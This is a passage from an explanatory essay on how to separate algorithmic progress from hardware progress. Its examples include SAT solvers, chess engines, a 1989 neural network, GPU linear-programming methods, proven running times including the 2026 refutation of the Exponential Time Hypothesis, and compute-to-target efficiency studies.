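| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Virtual best of the new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The virtual best solver for old code on the new machine solves 124 instances, the same number as the virtual best for new code on the old machine. Individual new solvers on the old machine average 94 instances, against 80 for old solvers on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, which is fair for this test.

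The new machine alone adds 37 instances to the old virtual best and the new solvers alone add 37, but the two together add 111. This does not establish an interaction in speed, because a count of instances solved within a time limit does not measure running time. Suppose the new machine ran every program exactly 30 times faster and the new solvers were 30 times faster than the old ones on every machine. There would be no interaction, but the combined factor of 900 could still bring far more than twice as many instances under the limit as either change alone, depending on how hard the instances are. Measuring the interaction requires individual running times, and most of the runs that matter have none because they hit the limit.

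MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race and solved the most instances on the new machine, but on the old machine it solved the fewest of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected its data structures, its learning and restart policies, and heavy tuning towards modern hardware. A slow start may also have hurt it, because a Pentium III does perhaps only as much work in 900 seconds as a modern processor does in half a minute. Someone who tested only on the 1999 machine would conclude that solvers got worse between 2016 and 2019.

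To separate the effect of the algorithms from that of the programming, Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented several generations of the technique in a uniform style without hardware tricks. His backtracking solver finished 4 instances on the new machine and 6 on the old one, and his clause-learning solver finished 98 on the new machine and 31 on the old one.

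The set-up limited the new hardware in several ways. Only programs that use one processor core took part, because old computers had almost no parallelism, so most of the new machine went unused. The 512 MB cap removed the advantage of its 128 GB of memory. Fichte and colleagues also left out many instances from recent competitions because they were too large for the old computer. The old solvers with surviving source code benefited from a modern compiler. The source code for siege appears to be lost, and only the compiled program remains.

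Fichte and colleagues advise against repeating the challenge as an open contest. Developers of modern solvers would probably start optimising for old hardware, which would make the old solvers look worse than they are.

### Chess engines

Chess allows the same test with a better measure, because an engine keeps getting stronger as it gets more time. Players and engines have Elo ratings, and a player rated D points below the opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated 400 points lower should therefore score about one point in eleven games.

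Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran a modern chess engine, Stockfish, with less and less compute. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimates that Stockfish would have reached the same level on a 100 MHz 486 chip, which people could buy in 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports that Stockfish 8 rates about 3,400 under tournament conditions and still about 3,000 with the compute of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997. It puts the gap between the old engines and what their hardware allowed at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. Hippke concedes in a comment that the engine had 1 GB of memory, almost unheard of on a 486, but this probably matters little because Hippke also reports that memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

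The opposite experiment, running an old engine on a new computer, was harder. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, wanted to use the 1997 version of Fritz, but it is incompatible with modern testing software. Its rival Rebel 6 works through an adaptor, and it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. On the rating lists, Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium is 1,129 points below Stockfish. The rating formula predicts only about three draws in 1,000 games for a gap that large, so losing every game is little help in estimating its size.

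Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021, and a good desktop processor from each of those years. The newer processor searches about 8 times as many positions per second, and the old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Over eight years, these are annual rates of 0.260 log points for the hardware and 0.433 for the software. The split in rating points depends on how the gap is measured. Eight times the compute gave the old version 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap on a public rating list but only 30% of the 631-point gap that the Stockfish team measured by playing its versions against each other. Hippke therefore credits algorithms with 50–70% of the gain.

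These figures are not quite consistent. The first three doublings of compute added 63 points each, so the last two would have to add 95 each to close the 379-point gap, although engines normally gain less from each successive doubling. Hippke's matches used games of 30 seconds or less, and he regarded 100 games as the minimum for a useful result, so some of the discrepancy is probably noise.

AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked for these tests, and offered up to $10,000 for them, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), because a single ratio of old to new compute mixes better methods with methods better suited to big computers. He proposed two matches. The first would measure how little compute the new engine needs to beat the old engine on its original hardware. The second would measure how much compute the old engine needs to beat the new engine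 on new hardware. If the new engine needed 1% of the old engine's compute in the first match, and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new engine's compute in the second, the algorithm effect would be ln 100 = 4.6 at the old level of play and ln 10,000 = 9.2 at the new one. The difference of 4.6 would be adaptation. Christiano wanted the smaller effect for forecasting, since it measures what research on methods achieves without the help of growing computers. It may understate progress, though, because few people still work on chess for very small computers.

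Hippke's factor of 32 was measured at the new level, so it includes adaptation. The estimate for Deep Blue is closer to the old level, but it covers different years and engines, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The comments under Christiano's post contain an empty four-cell table for a 1997 and a 2021 engine, each run on a 1997 and a 2021 PC. One commenter predicted that algorithms would account for about 70% of the gain.

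Chess rating lists alone cannot show how old and new programs each perform on old and new machines, because the testers change their computers too. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a jump in 2008 equal to four years of normal progress on the Swedish rating list, and attributes it partly to new hardware in the contest.

### A 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

Machine learning has few tests of this kind, partly because old code is scarce. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network from 1989 that read handwritten digits from postal codes. The original, by Yann LeCun and colleagues, had about 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop trained his version in about 90 seconds without using its graphics processor, roughly 3,000 times faster.

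The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from a later collection. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper leaves out. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with the 102 that LeCun and colleagues reported.

Karpathy then kept the size of the network and the amount of data fixed and added modern methods. A newer loss function and training rule cut the errors from 82 to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, which gives the network more variety to learn from, brought them to 43. Randomly switching off some units during training and using a simpler formula for each unit brought them to 32, about 60% fewer than at the start. The finished network is no slower to use, but training took nearly four times as much computation, so in 1989 it would have needed almost 12 days instead of three. The gain is smaller if measured as the compute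 needed for a fixed result. The drop in errors may also be slightly overstated, because he checked each change against the same test digits.

Some modern ideas did not help at this size. Karpathy could not get a tiny version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to match the older type of network. Other standard techniques, such as the shortcuts that let signals skip layers, mostly help keep training stable in much larger networks. These inventions would have been of little use on the computers people had in 1989, which is another example of Christiano's adaptation.

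The old code trained more slowly on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, than on the laptop's ordinary processor, because the network was tiny and the 1989 procedure handled one image at a time. Karpathy expected the chip to give a further speed-up of around 100 times if he processed all the images together, which would mean changing the algorithm. The hardware effect of the A100 here is therefore negative for the old procedure and could be very large for a new one.

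### Linear programs on graphics chips

A graphics chip (GPU) has thousands of small cores and is fast when they all do the same arithmetic on different numbers. Simplex suits GPUs poorly because each move to a new corner depends on the one before. Barrier methods solve a system of linear equations at every step, which *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* describes as typically the part that takes the most computation. When the matrix is mostly zeros, much of that work has to happen in a fixed order.

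First-order methods need only multiplications of the constraint matrix by a list of numbers, and a GPU can split those among its cores. The best known is PDLP, which Google researchers published in 2021. Its descendants include cuPDLPx and the LP code in Nvidia's cuOpt. They build on an iteration called the primal-dual hybrid gradient. For the diet problem, it keeps an amount x for each food and a price p for each nutrient. If A holds the nutrient contents, b the requirements and c the costs, one step is

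x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀp))

p_new = max(0, p + σ(b − A(2x_new − x)))

where τ and σ are step sizes. The method buys more of a food when its nutrients are worth more than the food costs, and raises the price of a nutrient that is in short supply. With both step sizes at 0.3 and everything starting at zero, the amount of each food after successive steps is 0, 0.51, 1.004, 1.095, 1.035 and 0.995. It circles in on the right answer, 1, without ever landing on it exactly.

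Simplex ends at an exact corner, which complicates every speed comparison with a first-order solver. A first-order solver stops when its errors fall below a tolerance, and a loose tolerance can save most of the work. A planner may need only four correct digits, but a MILP solver that uses the LP to decide where to branch often needs an exact corner. Barrier methods have a similar problem, and the *Overview* describes the usual remedy, a "crossover" in which simplex takes over near the end. Timings that include this step for only one of two programs do not compare the same result.

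It is also hard to say how much of the gain is algorithmic. Suppose a barrier code takes 100 seconds on both an ordinary processor and a GPU, while a first-order code takes 1,000 seconds on the ordinary processor and 20 on the GPU. These numbers are invented, but the design of the methods would lead one to expect this pattern on some large problems. Moving from the barrier code on the ordinary processor to the first-order code on the GPU gives a speed-up of 5, or 1.61 log points. Changing only the code makes the run ten times slower, an effect of −2.30, and changing only the machine has no effect, so the interaction is 3.91.

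Only the speedup measured on one fixed processor can safely be called algorithmic. PDLP added techniques such as restarting the iteration and rescaling the constraints to the basic method, and anyone can time both versions on the same chip. The speedup from running the same first-order code on a GPU instead of an ordinary processor is a hardware effect. Replacing a barrier method with a first-order one is worthwhile because GPUs exist, so its gain belongs in the interaction between algorithm and hardware.

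Mittelmann's LP benchmarks cannot separate method from chip, because the GPU programs in them differ from the rest in both.

### Why FLOP is not a neutral unit

Counting operations looks like a way round all of this, since a count does not depend on the machine. But it leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for memory, which can be most of the total. As a rough rule,

time ≈ max(operations / peak speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

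Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations and move 5 × 10¹² bytes a second. Method A needs 10¹³ operations and moves 10¹² bytes, so its arithmetic takes 0.01 seconds but its memory traffic takes 0.2. Method B needs twice the operations but moves half the bytes, so it finishes in 0.1 seconds. B is therefore twice as fast as A on this chip, although it is half as efficient when measured in FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modelled how fast large language models produce text. It found that speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth, and that network delays between chips are a critical bottleneck. It also found that large models can run twice as fast at no extra cost with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. The drafts and rejected tokens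 add operations, so a FLOP count would make this improvement look like a step backwards.

The problem is worst for AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. Each call starts from a long history, and the chip keeps its earlier calculations on that history in a cache instead of repeating them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on this kind of work. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. Memory size, memory speed and the links between chips all affect the result. The index rates one of Nvidia's GB300 chips as equal to eight of its older H200s, a much bigger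 advantage than its peak arithmetic speed suggests.

Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all AI chips sold up to mid-2026. Their capacity for agent work rose 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. An analyst who divided the growth in work done by the growth in FLOP would get a factor of 1.77, or 0.57 log points a year. They would count this as algorithmic progress even if nobody had improved any method.

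The index models what the hardware could do and leaves out how good the software is. In a check with the language model Kimi K3, the Russian report says, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If programmers later close that gap, the same chip will do about twice the work, and the whole gain will show up as better code in a test on fixed hardware. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, instead times real systems on agent work, with caching and speculative decoding switched on. That gives a more accurate figure for what users get today, but it again combines the effects of the chip and the software.

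## Measuring progress by proven running times

Computer scientists also compare methods without running them, by proving how many steps each method needs on an input of size n and comparing the formulas. They don't need to find old hardware, renew expired software licences or decide how to score unfinished runs. This let Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, cover more than a hundred problems and count progress from 1940 onwards. However, a formula can improve enormously without any user noticing, and comparing formulas misses even large speedups that leave them unchanged.

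### Counting steps

The worst-case running time of a method is the largest number of steps it can take on any input of size n. A simple method for sorting file names might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, which is 500,500 for 1,000 names. For large n the n² term dominates, so computer scientists usually drop the rest and write O(n²), which means that the number of steps stays below C × n² for some fixed number C once n is large enough.

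The maximum subarray problem shows how such formulas improve. Given a list of n numbers, some of them negative, the task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. The obvious method, from 1977, adds up the numbers between every possible start and end point, which takes about n³ steps. Keeping a running total avoids most of the adding and reduces this to n². In 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that reads the list once and tracks the best sum ending at the current number. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2 those sums are 3, −2, 4 and 6, and the largest, 6, is the answer. For a million numbers, the obvious method takes about 10¹⁸ steps and Kadane's about 10⁶. The formula can't improve further, because every method has to read all n numbers.

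### The survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson wanted to know whether LP solvers, the example behind the presidential council's claim, were typical. They used the coursework of 20 leading computer science programmes to pick 11 subfields. For each subfield, they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s where one existed, 57 in all. Each problem discussed in a textbook became an "algorithm family" if at least one research paper addressed it, which gave 113 families. They then searched more than 1,137 papers for methods that lowered the worst-case running-time formula, and found an average of 1.44 improvements per family after the original method.

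The paper converts a change of formula into a yearly rate by fixing n, dividing the old method's step count by the new one's to get the speed-up, and finding the constant yearly factor that would produce it over the years between the two methods. It reports that factor minus one, so a factor of 1.15 is an improvement of 15% a year, or 0.14 log points. For comparison, it measures hardware progress from 1978 to 2017 with SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed. It excludes three algorithm families whose formulas were too different to compare, leaving 110.

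| Input size n | Median improvement per year | The same in log points | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 0.058 | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 0.140 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 0.247 | 43% |

There are two clusters of families that the median does not show. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because a method with a polynomial formula such as n³ replaced one with an exponential formula such as 2ⁿ. The exact rates in that group mean very little, because no one would have run the old method on large inputs. At n = 1,000, for example, going from 2ⁿ to n³ is a speed-up of about 10²⁹². It is better to think of these problems as having become solvable at such sizes.

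Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson can't tell whether this is because many methods are already optimal, because the easy ideas are gone, or because researchers have moved to approximate methods. With so few improvements per family, a yearly rate averages one or two jumps over long periods without improvement, so it is a poor guide to when the next will come.

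### One improvement, several rates

Suppose researchers replace a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n, and the gain is spread over 40 years.

| n | n² | n log₂ n | Speed-up | Annual rate (log points) | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,966 | 100 | 0.115 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 1.99 × 10⁷ | 50,172 | 0.271 | 31% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2.99 × 10¹⁰ | 33.4 million | 0.433 | 54% |

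Every row describes the same discovery, but the rate depends on n, the amount of data the user has, so a rate quoted without n is incomplete. Sherry and Thompson find that, for their median algorithm family, algorithmic progress overtakes hardware progress only at n = 1.06 trillion.

A well-known example from scientific computing is the Poisson equation, which describes, among other things, the electric potential around a set of charges. Programs solve it on a three-dimensional grid with n points along each side. The number of steps fell from about n⁷ to about n³, a gain of n⁴. At n = 64 that is a factor of 16 million, or 24 doublings, which *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) compares with 24 doublings of transistor density over an equivalent period. The claim that algorithms kept pace with Moore's law holds only at that grid size, because at n = 128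 the gain from algorithms is 16 times larger while the gain from chips is the same.

### What the formulas leave out

Ignoring constant factors can reverse a comparison between two methods. If the n log n method in the table needs 100 steps for each step in the formula, it is about as fast as the n² method at n = 1,000 and about 500 times faster at n = 1,000,000. The size at which a new method becomes faster is its crossover point.

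Sherry and Thompson checked how much this matters by reconstructing the actual step counts, constants included, of the first and last methods in 65% of the families. The improvements were nearly the same with and without the constants, which is good evidence for those families. They concede that this may not carry over to the other 35%, since complicated methods tend to have constants that are both large and hard to work out. Matrix multiplication is the standard example. As far as they know, nobody has ever implemented the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method or its successors, because the constants are huge.

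The survey leaves out methods that give approximate answers, spread the same work over more processors or save only memory, but Koch and colleagues counted gains from using several processor cores as algorithmic. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) does the same analysis for memory and finds that nearly 80% of families have had no improvement in their formula since the original method. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) finds that approximation can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger than exact methods do. A user who can accept a slightly worse answer may have seen far more progress than the survey records.

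When one exponential method replaces another, Sherry and Thompson set the improvement to zero, on the grounds that the problem went from "too large to do" to "too large to do". This is sensible at the sizes they study, but it can leave out large gains at smaller sizes. In 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three parts, trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The best methods before October 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ, ignoring smaller factors. With 100 variables, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years for 2ⁿ steps and seven minutes for 1.307ⁿ. At n = 1,000, the smallest size in the survey, neither method is feasible, so the survey doesn't count the gain.

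Worst cases may also be very different from the instances people need to solve. Sherry and Thompson write that exponential problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n places, are often infeasible at n = 100. Yet in May 2004 researchers finished proving that a route through 24,978 places in Sweden was the shortest possible, after the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). One solved instance doesn't contradict a worst-case formula, but it shows that the formula can be a poor guide to the running time for a particular map.

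### Simplex and the ellipsoid method

Linear programming is the classic case of an algorithm running much faster in practice than its worst-case bound suggests. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs whose feasible region is a slightly squashed cube, and on which the usual simplex method of the time visits every corner. A cube in 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰ corners, so at a million steps a second the method would take about 36 years. Its worst-case running time is therefore exponential, but on real problems it normally needs only a few steps per constraint.

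In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every LP in polynomial time. The method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain a solution. It tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side cannot contain a solution, so the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around the other half and tests again. The trouble is that the new ellipsoid is barely smaller. With n variables, the volume shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2n) per step, or 0.05% for 1,000 variables. Pinning down the solution to one more decimal digit in every direction means shrinking the volume by a factor of 10ⁿ, which takes about

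2n² × ln 10 ≈ 4.6 million steps

and each step updates a table of n² = 1,000,000 numbers. Simplex would typically finish a problem with 1,000 constraints in a few thousand steps. The ellipsoid method really does take about as long as its bound, whereas simplex almost never comes near its own.

The survey counts the move from simplex to the ellipsoid method as a transformation because the worst-case running time falls from exponential to polynomial, but planners who switched would have lost a great deal of time. The 3,300-fold average gain that Bixby measured for linear programming codes between 1988 and 2004 came in large part from better handling of sparse matrices and better choices of step, which do not change the worst-case bound.

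Still, the theory was useful. Khachiyan's proof set off a search for methods that were both polynomial and fast, and in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published one. Today's barrier codes descend from it. Theorists also partly explained why simplex is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that if small random errors disturb the numbers in an LP, a version of simplex needs only polynomially many steps on average. Simplex takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's cubes only because their numbers are so exactly arranged.

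### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The largest recent advance by this measure came from AI systems, and it has had no effect on running times so far. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some constant ε > 0, no method solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. If it is true, better methods could still reduce the constant in the exponent, as the step from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ did, but never to zero.

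On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm, found by an AI model, that does push it to zero. The running time, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give it, is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding one. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually drops below εn for every ε > 0, which makes the running time subexponential. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) slightly improves the bound by removing the log log n factor for formulas whose number of clauses grows only in proportion to n.

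If logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden in the O is 1, which is a generous assumption, the new formula gives 2^(967,000) steps at a million variables, against 2^(386,000) for 1.307ⁿ. The new method would pull ahead only at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

The true constants are much worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) works them out from the main term of the proven bound and then improves them. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover point fell from 2^(33,858) clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate fell from 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). OpenAI's main algorithm tries every assignment when a formula has fewer than about 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables.

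The reason is how Anthropic's algorithm saves work. It turns the formula into a network of K nodes, where each pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and counts solutions by summing over all the strings. It rewrites this sum as several sums that take less work to compute, merges the nodes into groups and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Each extra round requires squaring K and cuts the exponent by a factor of about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent falls as 1/√(log K), and halving it means raising K to the fourth power. Majdoddin proves that for general 3-SAT, no algorithm with this grid structure can gain anything on formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants.

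So the result does not speed up any practical solver. Majdoddin notes that both companies' papers plainly describe their algorithms as not meant to be run, and no developer appears to have reported a faster SAT solver based on them. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, called the refutation "still a theoretical result", though one that opens up possibilities, in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences. The survey's zero rule misses the gain to 1.307ⁿ but is right about this result, because 3-SAT was infeasible both before and after it at any n a user could write down.

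The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters more for judging how much room for improvement is left. When the best algorithm for a problem has not improved for decades, a proof that no faster one exists shows that there is nothing left to find. For hard problems, hundreds of such proofs assumed the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that most of these results hold almost unchanged under an older assumption from 1990, which is equivalent to 3-SAT having no algorithm that runs in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to violate it. For finding a round trip through all n points of a network drawn without crossing lines, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out anything faster than about 2^(√n) steps, and the 1990 assumption rules out 2^(n^0.49). If the 1990 assumption holds, problems that seemed to have little room for improvement before October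 2026 still have little.

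## Counting the compute needed to reach a fixed score

Training a neural network has no natural endpoint, unlike running a solver, so researchers pick a score that an older system reached and work out how much compute each later method needs to match it. The answer depends on which score they pick and how much effort has gone into reaching it with less compute.

### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown, who did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million labelled training images. Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. That is where an open-source version of AlexNet ends up (the original 2012 paper reported 83.0%). They trained open-source versions of later networks, mostly with the settings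 that came with the code, and noted how many epochs, or full passes through the training images, each one needed to match AlexNet. The total is then

compute = 3 × operations per image × 1.28 million images × epochs

The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, which makes a prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much compute. The formula printed in the paper omits this factor, and the table of totals gives its figures in a unit 86 times too large, but the numbers fit only with the factor included and the unit corrected. AlexNet took 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 epochs, or 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0 took 0.39 billion operations per image and 4 epochs, or 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is 44 times less.

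| Network | Year | Epochs needed | Operations per image (billions) | Total (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

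The series includes a network only if it reached the target with less compute than any earlier one. VGG-11, another network from 2014, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet, so it is left out, even though its final accuracy was higher. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the epochs, while the ShuffleNets saved mostly by reducing the compute per image.

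A 44-fold gain in seven years means that the compute needed halved about every 16 months. For comparison, Hernandez and Brown give an 11-fold gain for hardware. They calculated this from Moore's law rather than by measuring chips. A doubling every two years gives 2^3.5, or about 11, over seven years.

They also made rougher estimates for translation and games, using published compute figures. The annual rates below follow from their doubling times.

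| Score to match | Later method | Gain | Doubling time | Annual rate (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | EfficientNet | 44 | 16 months | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, images | EfficientNet | 10 | 17 months | 0.49 |
| Seq2Seq, translation | Transformer | 61 | 6 months | 1.39 |
| GNMT, translation | Transformer | 9 | 4 months | 2.08 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | AlphaZero | 8 | 4 months | 2.08 |
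| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | OpenAI's own rerun | 5 | 25 days | 10.1 |

The last row shows how measuring over a short period can inflate an annual rate. Over a full year, 10.1 log points would be a gain of about 25,000-fold. OpenAI had trained its Dota program for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, so some of the original compute went on adapting to the changes. The Go and Dota rows each compare two systems from a single lab. The translation rows cover a wider field, but the factor of 61 relies on a report from the Transformer's creators that it passed the old score about 20% of the way through training. Comparing the two complete training runs would give a factor of 12.

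### Counting samples instead

In reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, samples can be scarcer than compute, because a robot's attempts are slow and wear out the robot. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published training curves to find how many samples each method took to first reach a given score. The number halved every 10 to 18 months on 57 Atari games. For controlling simulated bodies, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received the exact state of the simulation, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only pixels. Together these results span 4 to 24 months, a wider range than the 5 to 18 months that Ho and colleagues quote.

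Much of the spread comes from the choice of target score. On Atari, the doubling time is 11 months for the score of DQN, a program from 2015, and 18 months for that of C51, a stronger program from 2017. For the C51 target, the way of fitting the trend matters even more, because the record changed only once in three years. Fitting only the record-setting results gives a doubling time of 1.2 months. Fitting the best result so far at each publication date gives 17.8 months, and extending the line to August 2020, by which time nothing new had arrived, gives 42.6 months.

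Programs can also use more compute to learn from fewer samples. Another program, Rainbow, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on short training runs when researchers changed its settings, mainly by updating the network more often for each sample. One of those versions used 32 times as much compute per sample. Some of this progress would shrink or disappear if it were measured in FLOP. Dorner also warns about extending the trends. For one simulated walking task, the fitted line predicts that a program will learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

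### Thresholds, tuning and uncounted runs

On ImageNet, the choice of threshold had little effect on the estimated doubling time. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold, but the doubling time would have lengthened by less than two months. Their doubling times for AlexNet-level and ResNet-50-level accuracy are also nearly the same.

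For a fixed pair of methods, the threshold can matter much more. ResNet-50 needed 20 times as much compute as EfficientNet-b0 to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but only 10 times as much as the slightly larger EfficientNet-b1 to reach its own final accuracy. This seems to be because ResNet-50 is too big for the easier target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it, the compute it needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 2.1, which accounts for the whole difference. Studies that fit one trend to hundreds of models don't depend entirely on one such target.

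Tuning had a bigger effect. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the standard recipe cuts it tenfold after 30 epochs. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline, which often made the measured efficiency 2 to 4 times higher without changing the final accuracy much. They left AlexNet on its original schedule. EfficientNet's four-epoch result comes from a special run in which one of its creators shortened the warm-up phase from five epochs to one. So part of the 44-fold gain comes from tuning modern networks to reach an old accuracy target. Hernandez and Brown argue that the gain is understated, because only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet's accuracy and more tuning of later networks could only raise the gain. That's true, but AlexNet might have gained from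 a smoother schedule too, and a fair test would spend the same effort on both.

The count also covers only the final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search through many candidate networks, and the 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP includes none of that search. The count leaves out savings outside the final run too, such as the failed runs avoided by a method that trains stably over a wide range of settings.

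Hernandez and Brown assume that efficiency gains measured at an old score also apply to training runs at the frontier. They multiply the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain at AlexNet's accuracy, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency). But the 25-fold gain comes from ShuffleNet, a network for mobile phones, and their measurements can't show that it carries over to a run thousands of times larger.

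They think 25 is more likely too low than too high, partly because translation improved faster, and partly because the method starts counting only after someone has reached a score. The series therefore leaves out AlexNet's own large advance over what came before. They suggest that scaling up the 2013 version of DQN until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. This is a guess, though a reasonable one. The method tracks how fast the compute needed to match old achievements falls, but reaching a new one may take ideas of a different kind.

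### Contests with a fixed target

Contests make the comparison cleaner by publishing the target in advance. In DawnBench, an early contest, entrants competed to train a model to ResNet-50's accuracy at the lowest cost. The cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in about a year, a factor of 184. Dorner points out that a second early entry had cost $1,113, which would make the factor 88. The fall reflects cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips as well as better methods.

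MLPerf Training, the best-known contest of this kind, has the same problem. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, it measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. Entrants choose their own hardware and how much of it to use. In the June 2026 round, NVIDIA reached the target for the language model DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes with 8,192 chips, and the target for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 4.46 minutes with 1,024 chips. That is about 276 and 76 chip-hours, so these targets cover only a small part of what it takes to build such models. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the company's newer GB300 systems are up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at equal scale, which is a hardware gain. AMD (2026) entered a training recipe that uses 4-bit numbers, which is partly a better method and partly a feature of the chip. The set of targets also changes, and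 MLCommons (2026) added two new benchmarks in the June round. MLPerf is useful to someone buying a computer, but its records cannot be used to track algorithmic progress over time.

MLCommons also runs AlgoPerf, which isolates the training algorithm by fixing the models and the hardware. It limits how much tuning an entrant may do for each task, so the result accounts for at least some of the tuning effort.

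### The NanoGPT speedrun

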